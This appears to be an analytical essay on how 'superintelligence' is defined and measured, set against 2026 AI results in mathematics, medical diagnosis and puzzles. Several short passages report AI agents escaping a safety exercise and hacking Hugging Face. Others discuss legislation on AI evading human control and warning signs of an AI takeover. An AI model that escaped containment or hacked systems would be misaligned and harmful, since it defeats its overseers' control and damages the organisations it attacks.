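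This is the individual standard with no required margin. A percentile scale can't show how far a system exceeds the best human, because it stops at 100. A chess program rated 2,900 would score about 57% against a champion rated 2,850, and one rated 3,600 would score about 99%, but both outperform 100% of humans. The scale also can't express the organisation standard, because it ranks people one at a time. The company's 2026 report, *From AGI to ASI*, defines superintelligence more strictly, by comparison with large groups of experts.

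Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", which he still uses in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Its owners could run millions of copies, each at ten to a hundred times human speed, which he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A single copy might not meet the individual standard, because people could still be better in some fields, but the copies together might meet the organisation standard if they worked together well.

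In January 2025, Amodei used another wording, AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", according to notes on AI by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood. If "almost all humans" means 99.99% of the world's eight billion people, then 800,000 people are still at least as smart as the AI.

### Meta, Microsoft and Musk

Some companies add an adjective to "superintelligence". In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would build "personal superintelligence", which would help each user pursue their own goals. He told investors the same day that Meta defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. Taken literally, that definition is very broad, but it doesn't specify whose intelligence the AI must surpass, and "personal" describes only who would use the AI.

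Microsoft's term is "humanist superintelligence". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the company's superintelligence team, described it as advanced capabilities that "work for, in service of, people and humanity", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks*. Many ordinary tools also serve people, so this phrase can't be used to decide which systems qualify. Suleyman has also said that the systems he has in mind tend to be specific to one domain. The definitions from Good, Bostrom, and Genewein and colleagues would all exclude such systems, however capable they were.

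Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, distinguishes the two standards unusually clearly. In March 2024 he predicted on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. At Davos in January 2026 he moved both dates back by a year or two. Each forecast puts about four years between the two. If he was adding up brainpower as Kurzweil did, AI's total would have to double 33 times to go from matching one person to matching eight billion, or about once every six weeks for four years. He has not explained his comparison, and he may mean all the world's AIs together rather than a single system.

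### A petition with the definition outside the demand

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. A background paragraph describes AI companies' goal as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The demand that people sign does not define superintelligence. It calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

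"All humans" is as ambiguous here as it was in the CNN story. An AI that outdid every individual scientist but not a good laboratory would be banned if the phrase means each person separately, but allowed if it means everyone together. Two people could therefore sign the same words and disagree about whether the ban covers such an AI.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists some of the first signatories, including Steve Bannon, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the actor Stephen Fry. It seems unlikely that they all had the same definition in mind. The blogger TheZvi, explaining his signature in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, identified superintelligence with the "it" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.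 The loose wording probably made it easier to assemble a broad coalition, though the organisers have not said they chose it for that reason.

### Two bills that define superintelligence

Lawmakers need more precision, because somebody has to enforce what they write. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Senate that September. They define artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily acquire through modification, all of these characteristics:

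- it can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives;
- it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks";
- it could potentially modify itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control, posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

Under this definition, a superintelligence need not be smarter than anybody, because matching people is enough. An AI exactly as good as a typical office worker at most tasks would have the second characteristic. The other two characteristics, which concern what the AI can do by itself and whether people can stop it, largely take the place of the margin over human ability in older definitions.

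Because the condition about self-modification includes the words "potentially" and "plausibly", a regulator would only have to show that the AI might rewrite itself, not that it ever had. A developer would find it almost impossible to rule that out.

In practice, little in the bill turns on the definition. A developer's duties begin when it trains a system with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must then join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and other material on request. If it refuses, the fine is at least $1 million a day. To prove a violation, the government would need evidence of the refusal and an estimate of the computing. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 10¹² parameters and 2 × 10¹³ tokens of training text therefore needs

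6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations,

which is just over the line. The limit in MIRI's draft treaty is a hundred times lower. The bill's definition of superintelligence matters mainly for the department's reports to Congress. These would assess whether AI could reach superintelligence and propose ways to prevent or manage it, possibly including nationalisation.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, which would be permanent, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions, and an AI that meets either would be illegal. The first covers AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could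 easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

Sanders and Casar probably borrowed from Hawley and Blumenthal, since much of their first definition repeats the same phrasing. But Sanders and Casar left out autonomy and self-modification, and changed "most domains" to "a broad range". The result is close to an ordinary definition of AGI. A company that built AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it would almost certainly break the ban on superintelligence, even if humanity could easily switch the machine off.

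Their other definition resembles the one in MIRI's draft treaty, which is based on an AI's ability to destroy humanity. But theirs sets a lower bar than the humanity standard, because undermining a government takes much less than defeating everyone, and small groups of people have managed it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's announcement mentioned an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident supports his worry about control, but it doesn't show that the agents were smarter than the people who lost control of them.

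Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". A prosecutor would therefore have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that an AI matched "human" performance, and the defence would ask which human the law meant. American courts traditionally resolve serious ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour, so a court might well decide that "human" meant the best experts. That would make the ban much narrower than it looks.

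The table compares these wordings. An empty margin means that any lead would do, or that the wording does not require one.

| Who | Date | Which humans | Margin | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023 | None; the comparison is with AGI | "Dramatically more capable" | Not specified |
| Altman, interview | 2025 | OpenAI's research team, and Altman | | AI research and running OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind, *Levels of AGI* | 2023 | Every individual | | Wide range of non-physical tasks |
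| Google DeepMind, *From AGI to ASI* | 2026 | Large groups of experts | Reliably better, and about ten times faster | Virtually all tasks |
| Amodei, "powerful AI" | 2024 | A Nobel Prize winner | | Most relevant fields |
| Zuckerberg | 2025 | "Human intelligence" | | Every way |
| Suleyman | 2025 | None | | Often one domain |
| Musk | 2024 | All humans combined | | Not specified |
| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | "All humans" | "Significantly" | "Essentially all cognitive tasks" |
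| Hawley and Blumenthal | 2025 | "Human" performance | | Most domains or tasks, plus autonomy and self-modification |
| Sanders and Casar | 2026 | "Human" performance, or humanity | | A broad range of domains, or the ability to disempower humanity |

### Regulating without the word

Three other proposals in Congress would regulate the most advanced models and the companies that make them, even if those models are not superintelligent. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The comparison mentions no superintelligence threshold in any of the three.

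In the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a company's duties depended on its revenue and spending. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) puts a developer in the "large" tier if it has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of qualifying spending. The "very large" tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in qualifying spending. A regulator could check these figures without testing any model. But a start-up that spent $2 billion on a model before selling anything would be in neither tier, however capable the model was.

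*The FRONTIER Act* (2026) also defines catastrophic risk, by harm instead of intelligence. There must be a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or "evading control" by its developer or user. A regulator would have to show a causal link between the model and the harm, but not compare the model with any human.

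The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the words "single incident" were not in an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. Ten accidents that each killed six people, 60 deaths in total, might have counted under that draft but would not count under the July version.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations checking the evidence. The burden of satisfying the regulator would fall largely on the company.

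Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which refers to "frontier artificial intelligence" and never to superintelligence. Under the act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models against federal safety standards, even before a company used a model internally. Hashim and colleagues point out that regulators could also require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities".

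A rate limit compares each model with the one before, so nobody has to decide which humans the model surpasses. Amodei asked for something similar when he called for a "speed limit" on AI on the same day as Altman and Brockman's post. A rate limit can delay a dangerous level of ability but not prevent it. If a model has a tenth of some dangerous ability and companies may at most double it each year, they could reach the dangerous level in about three years and four months. Altman and Brockman's limit is on the level itself, so it could in principle keep models below the dangerous level indefinitely, if anyone could measure where that level was.

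The White House has adopted the word, but its policy doesn't depend much on how the word is defined. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence. By December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the year to hire external safety auditors, who can start work without anyone deciding whether a developer's AI is a superintelligence.

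### An argument about handing over decisions

In November 2026 AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Altman told the New York Times that he and Brockman agreed this would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Axios then reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would give AI this power, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Amodei told Newsweek it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured giving up human free will, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

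They were at least partly talking about different things. A driverless car makes life-critical decisions many times a minute without being superintelligent. Someone could accept that and still agree with Altman that no machine should set the course of society. The disagreement was about which decisions people hand over and whether they can take them back. A shared definition of superintelligence would not have settled it, because a company could give real power to a fairly stupid AI or use a brilliant one only as an adviser.

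### Has marketing softened the word?

The commenter on LessWrong thought marketing was taking over the word "superintelligence", and Meta and Microsoft are possible examples. Both attached the word to products or teams, along with reassuring adjectives. Companies have an interest in a looser meaning because it lets them announce success sooner. This explanation is an inference about their motives, however, and some of the definitions don't fit it. Google DeepMind's definition became stricter between 2023 and 2026. OpenAI first compared superintelligence with AGI and later with the smartest humans assisted by AI, which is also a demanding standard. The loosest definitions in the table come from members of Congress, who don't sell AI. They have a different reason to set a low threshold, since a ban that took effect only when an AI could defeat humanity might come too late.

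In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, argues that the grandest definition serves companies, rather than accusing them of weakening it. If a machine might save or destroy humanity, he says, its builders become "humanity's reluctant guardians", and ordinary questions about profit, working conditions and pollution look petty. He points out that people have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-20th century. He thinks such a date is close enough to justify huge investment but far enough away to delay accountability.

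He also writes that "artificial general intelligence" quickly displaced "artificial intelligence" in public debate, and that "superintelligence" then appeared to be the inevitable next step. Meanwhile, AI without general intelligence was already harming content moderators and warehouse workers. He wants the public to decide what kinds of AI to build, and gives examples such as worker-controlled data trusts.

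O'Sullivan is right that talk of superintelligence can raise money and attention for the people who warn about it, but that doesn't make their claims false. His argument also fits the companies better than it fits the Future of Life Institute's campaign, which uses an equally grand definition to demand that the companies stop. He wrote before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. That proof makes it harder to treat machines that outdo the best humans mainly as a story for investors. His point about neglected workers doesn't depend on whether such machines are possible.

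Marketing can exaggerate a word's meaning as well as soften it. In 2024, Nerlich found a similar example in a news article that quoted Bostrom's definition without naming him, then added a line, apparently from an IBM blog, about an "inexhaustible, hyper-intelligent super-being". She thought the word was drifting back towards the divine sense it had in 1822.

Another explanation is that words usually widen in meaning once the things they name start to exist. "Robot" first meant an artificial worker in a 1920 play, and it now covers welding arms and vacuum cleaners. Advertisers helped widen it, but people also needed a word for the machines they had. A signatory of the Statement wrote in Asia Times that superintelligence "isn't just hype" and had gone from science fiction to a concrete engineering goal. Engineers need milestones to work toward such a goal, and people are likely to call some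 of those milestones superintelligence before anyone reaches it.

People were using the word loosely long before any company was selling superintelligence. The last example Nerlich took from the Oxford English Dictionary, dated 2007, describes film nerds whose "superintelligence makes up for social and physical limitations". Lockwood thought that talk of achieving superintelligence had "scaled back significantly" by 2025, citing Altman's remark that AGI was "not a super-useful term". That may describe Altman fairly well, but it is hard to reconcile with Meta and Microsoft, which both named teams after superintelligence that year.

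If marketing were the main cause of the looser usage, a company's advertisements should use the word more loosely than its technical papers do in the same year. If ordinary drift in meaning were the main cause, the papers should also use it more loosely over time. The contrast between Google DeepMind's strict report and Meta's friendly slogan could be due to marketing, but the two companies may simply disagree about what the word means.

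## Can the comparison be measured, and do today's systems pass?

Any test of superintelligence has to rank minds, which is difficult even when we already have their scores. Here are invented scores, out of 100, for two minds in three fields.

| Field | Mind A | Mind B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95 | 60 |
| Medicine | 70 | 65 |
| Negotiation | 40 | 75 |

If "smarter" means better in every field, neither mind is smarter, because A leads in mathematics and medicine and B leads in negotiation. Averaging the scores gives a winner, but which mind wins depends on the weights. A leads 68.3 to 66.7 with equal weights, but B leads 68.8 to 61.3 if negotiation counts double. The examiners could reverse the result by accident, since marking negotiation out of 200 has the same effect as doubling its weight.

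Requiring a lead in every field avoids the choice of weights but leaves most pairs of minds unranked. If abilities in k fields were unrelated, the chance that one of two randomly chosen minds led in all of them would be

2 × (1/2)ᵏ,

which is one in four for three fields and one in 512 for ten. People's abilities tend to go together, so people are easier to rank than this. A machine's abilities may not.

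### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to set the weights by mathematics. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn this into a single score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E.

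Here π is the agent, which could be a program, an animal or a person. An environment μ is any task in which the agent acts, observes what happens and receives rewards. E is the set of all such tasks that a computer could describe and whose total reward is limited. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ, so a simple task has a low K. Each extra bit of K halves a task's weight.

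The weights express Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter point out that ordinary intelligence tests already reward it. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. The test counts 10 as correct only because the rule behind it is simpler.

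The weights favor tasks with short descriptions. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in a task that takes 10 bits to describe, and nothing in any other task, scores 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. An agent that earns half the reward in a 3-bit task, and nothing elsewhere, scores 0.0625, 64 times as much. This is why the chess computer Deep Blue does very badly on the measure. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

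The weights are disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on performance in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the formula. Running a hospital takes far longer to describe than a number puzzle, so it gets almost no weight by comparison, even though it matters more to people. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the tasks. A language with a built-in command for chess would make chess a simple task and raise Deep Blue's score. Legg and Hutter admit that changing the language can change which of two agents ranks higher, and that they have no elegant solution.

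Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding K(μ) means proving that no shorter program would do, and there is no general way to tell whether a candidate program will eventually produce an answer or run for ever. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only "asymptotically computable", so estimates can approach the true value, but nobody can be certain they have reached it. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a random sample of environments instead. They compared this with testing whether a sequence of digits is random, where people can look for many patterns but can't rule out all of them.

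The measure doesn't include a threshold for superintelligence either. The highest possible score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Legg and Hutter did not know what a human would score. They wondered whether people would do much better than some learning programs, because so much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the senses.

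The measure is more general than the verbal definitions in that it doesn't depend on what is inside the agent. A company or the whole of humanity could be π, and nobody would have to decide whether it counts as one intellect. But speed doesn't affect the score, because the agent and the environment take turns, and the environment waits as long as necessary for each action. A speed superintelligence, such as an upload running a million times faster than the original person, would therefore get exactly the same score as that person.

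### Kelly's objection

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, thinks there is no single scale of intelligence. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he complained that Bostrom's book draws intelligence as a line from a small animal to a genius, as if it were loudness measured in decibels. Hanson had made a similar complaint about Vinge in 1998. Kelly went further in the version on his website, The Technium, calling "smarter than humans" a "meaningless concept". One of his examples, retold in Mind Matters' *Superintelligent AI Is Still a Myth* (2020), is that a squirrel can remember where it buried hundreds of nuts and would beat a Nobel Prize winner at finding them.

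The usual reply is that wide superiority doesn't need a single scale. Suppose a mind C scores 97 in mathematics, 90 in medicine and 85 in negotiation. It beats both A and B in every field, so it also has the higher average whatever weights the examiners choose. Good's and Bostrom's definitions both require this field-by-field superiority. The squirrel fails because it wins in one field and loses in nearly all the others. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on Princeton CITP's technology policy blog, also finds Kelly's arguments unconvincing.

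The reply still works if C has a few weaknesses. If C leads by 30 points in nine fields and trails by 10 in the tenth, its average is higher unless the tenth field carries more than three quarters of the total weight. But someone has to decide what counts as a field. If algebra, geometry and number theory count separately while medicine counts as one field, a machine brilliant only at mathematics looks much closer to superiority in "practically every field".

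Kelly's objection is stronger against words such as "much" and "far". Brock (2026) argues in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that people who build AI speak of intelligence in amounts without having justified the assumption that it comes in amounts. He cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that intelligence, as psychologists measured it, was "what the tests test". We can know that a machine is the better mathematician without knowing how much better it is. People can still give "far ahead" a usable meaning in a single field, such as how often the machine wins at chess or how many experts it would take to match its work. But there is no obvious way to convert a lead in chess into a lead in diplomacy.

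### Problems that a research community had not solved

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI has passed the best humans in a field. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that the conjecture concerns problems of finding the best of many possible arrangements. It implies that for many of these problems, finding an approximation even slightly better than the standard method's is NP-hard, so probably no fast method can do it.

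Specialists had not expected the proof so soon. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls that in 2006 he thought somebody would prove the conjecture by 2011. In January 2026 he expected it to take another 10 to 20 years. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI's proof.

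Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She told him that the AI had invented a "completely new bizarre code", unlike those researchers in the area normally use. She also found the paper too badly written for anyone to read without AI help. Explaining a proof is part of a mathematician's job, and the AI did this much worse than a good human author. But Gasarch reports that his colleague Lance Fortnow got a better-written version just by asking Claude for one.

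The second result concerns the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers, called matrices. The ordinary method takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 researchers had brought it down to about 2.371 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it published a proof that no method can do better. Many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

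Human researchers had improved the exponent by about 0.44 in 55 years. AI improved it by another 0.12 in a few months and then settled the question, so no future mind, however intelligent, can find a lower exponent. AI's advantage was in finding the idea. People could still understand and extend it, which a dog could not do with a human discovery. Maier lists several researchers who proved the 9/4 method again, some of whom extended it to number systems that OpenAI's first version did not cover.

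These results clearly bear on the individual standard, because the best mathematicians alive had tried these problems and failed. They also bear on the organisation standard, since a research community includes many university departments. It is less clear whether they meet the humanity standard, because anyone was free to try but humanity never made a serious joint effort. If 200 researchers each spent a quarter of their time on the Unique Games Conjecture for 24 years, that would be 1,200 years of work. Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years. Even 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 years, about 170 times as much. The AI beat what people had done by 2026, but a joint effort on that scale might have achieved a good deal more.

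Another difficulty is that people did some of the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, credits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis jointly to Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge. Good expected this kind of partnership to come before an ultraintelligent machine. In other cases the human share was very small. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes a new method for finding the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network, a problem on which computer scientists had sought such an advance for decades. The three researchers who published the method wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked, simplified and clarified the argument.

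### Doctors working alone

The medical evidence is also impressive, but the comparison is much weaker. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents acting as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Syzov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians, each working alone with reference materials, got 36% right. Mustafa Suleyman called the result a step towards "medical superintelligence".

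The physicians scored much higher when they could look things up. Park (2026), on the Korean news site iNews24, reports that they scored 22% without reference materials. In an earlier version of the study, 21 American and British doctors scored 19.9% against the system's 85%. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, those doctors had no access to search engines, textbooks, specialists or colleagues. Talking to colleagues might have raised the physicians' scores further.

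The arithmetic for groups solving a puzzle suggests how much. If each of four doctors independently has a 36% chance of finding the right diagnosis, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − 0.36)⁴ ≈ 0.83.

That equals the AI panel's score. Real doctors would do worse, because generalists are likely to miss the same cases and a group can reject a correct suggestion. Still, the calculation shows that a machine can more than double an individual's score and still might not beat a small team.

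Hospitals normally give cases this hard to specialists or teams, whom Microsoft did not include in the comparison. The study therefore doesn't show that the system meets even the individual standard, which requires beating the best specialist in each kind of case. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians, again generalists, scored 47%. A newer version might well pass a harder test, since the study's best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which are both older than GPT-6.2 Astra.

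### A test that people can finish

ARC-AGI-3 tests a more basic ability, solving unfamiliar interactive puzzles without being told the rules. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that humans could solve every puzzle environment, while the leading AI models scored below 1%. By November it had verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra in a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

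Which score to use depends on whether the adapted setup counts as part of the system or as outside help. The same question arises when a person uses a laptop.

Neither score could show superintelligence, because people can already solve everything on the test, which leaves little room to do better than them. The test is more useful for finding weaknesses. The 70.3% score suggests that in autumn 2026 a model that could invent new methods for old computer science problems still had trouble with some puzzles that humans could solve.

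### Applying the definitions

Whether today's systems count as superintelligent depends on the definition. The table lists a rough verdict for each kind of evidence. "Typical people" and "best people" are two readings of "humans" in Bostrom's 2014 wording.

| Definition | Mathematics | Diagnosis | Unfamiliar puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1997 | Met | Not tested | Not shown |
| Bostrom, 2014, typical people | Met | Probably met | Unclear |
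| Bostrom, 2014, best people | Met | Not tested | Not shown |
| Humanity standard | Met for some problems, as far as people had tried | Not tested | Not shown |

In mathematics, today's systems meet Bostrom's 1997 definition. Moshkovitz's description of the new code is also good evidence of scientific creativity, one of the three abilities the definition names. But none of these results tests the other two, general wisdom and social skills, and nobody has shown that any system meets the definition as a whole.

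If "humans" in his 2014 definition means typical people, the best systems arguably already exceed them greatly in most domains that rely on knowledge. An AI that beats trained physicians, for example, would beat an untrained person by even more. But "virtually all domains of interest" is a demanding requirement, and the standard ARC-AGI-3 result gives some reason to doubt that these systems meet it. If "humans" means the best people, the conclusion is the same as for the 1997 definition, except that the 2014 definition doesn't explicitly require a test of wisdom.

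Today's systems are furthest from the humanity standard. They have solved particular problems that everyone had failed to solve, but the standard applies to nearly all kinds of thinking. No comparable result shows AI outperforming all the people who develop medicines or run governments. Performance on many of those tasks also takes years to judge, so even if a system met the standard, confirming it would take time.

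Every definition in the table also requires one intellect to have all the necessary abilities. OpenAI's models proved the Unique Games Conjecture, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and MAI-DxO diagnosed the patients. Their best results combined describe the AI industry as a whole. Combining them is reasonable when asking how much AI could change the world, but it is more generous to machines than Bostrom was to people in 1997, when he compared a superintelligence with individual brains.

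### Has it arrived?

Writers in 2026 disagreed about whether superintelligence or the singularity had arrived, partly because they used different tests. Howlett (2026), writing in *Scientific American*, applied the individual standard to one field, mathematics. *The summer AI ate math* asked what happens when machines surpass "the most brilliant human minds", and answered that mathematicians were finding out.

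The mathematical physicist Peter Woit made a similar judgement in December, writing in *The Singularity* (Woit, 2026) that "the very narrow field of pure math research" had reached the singularity. By then OpenAI had also announced a disproof of the smooth Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about four-dimensional shapes, and Alpoge had announced proofs of a long list of major problems in number theory. Woit remarked that nobody had predicted what superintelligence would be like in practice, with information coming out in cryptic social media posts "surrounded by an immense sea of garbage". He did not think the singularity had reached fundamental physics yet.

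Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, argued more broadly that late November 2026 looked like the beginning of the singularity. He described the usual idea of the singularity as machines that outthink people, start to improve themselves and set off an intelligence explosion. His examples included the proofs, a proposed theory of quantum gravity, and a historian who used an OpenAI model to identify, in 22 minutes, the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808. These are good examples of machines outthinking people, or at least helping people outthink other people. They provide little evidence about whether AI is improving itself, which is the part of his description that would make the process accelerate.

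In VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), the journalist Carl Franzen wrote that a threshold had "clearly been crossed" but that a post-human singularity had not yet come, because human researchers still set the agenda, supply the first strategies and make sense of the results. This tests independence more than intelligence. A machine could far surpass everyone and still work only on problems that people gave it. Good hoped for a docile machine of that kind, which would be the safest kind of superintelligence but might never count as a singularity by Franzen's test.

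Forecasters mostly wrote as if superintelligence were close but still to come. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that experts thought it might arrive as soon as the following year, as AI sped up research and perhaps created a runaway loop. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) quoted Good's definition and noted that the AI Futures Project now expected an intelligence explosion to start in 2027. Good's argument implies that if an ultraintelligent machine already existed, the explosion would have begun or be about to begin.

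Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) avoided a general definition. In *AI #195*, he thought that if trends continued, "superintelligent AI researchers" might arrive within a year, and so might AIs that could do all remote work or overthrow governments, though he added that they might not. These are three different thresholds, and people could check the first two fairly easily. For example, if AI could do all remote work better and more cheaply than people, employers would have little reason to keep hiring people for it.

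Madgula (2026) argued in *Is ‘Superintelligence’ Really Coming For Us* that no technical definition is precise enough to determine when superintelligence arrives. This is true of most definitions, but the one from Genewein and colleagues is fairly precise about the number of experts, the time they have and the technology they may use. Its weakness is that nobody will run the test, which would require assembling those experts and taking away every tool invented since 2010.

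Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalled that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed on the warning signs that should come before an AI takeover: AI agents would break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, and AI would solve major mathematical problems. He wrote that "the wild prophecies have come true", and objected to people who respond to each new achievement by naming another that would finally change their minds.

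His complaint is fair against anyone who promised to worry once AI solved a famous problem and then chose a harder one, but it doesn't apply to everyone who says superintelligence hasn't arrived. The signs on his list were supposed to come before superintelligence, so seeing them is a reason to expect it soon and prepare, but they don't mean it is already here. Bostrom's 1997 definition has always included wisdom and social skills, so someone who still uses it can answer "not yet" without having moved the threshold.
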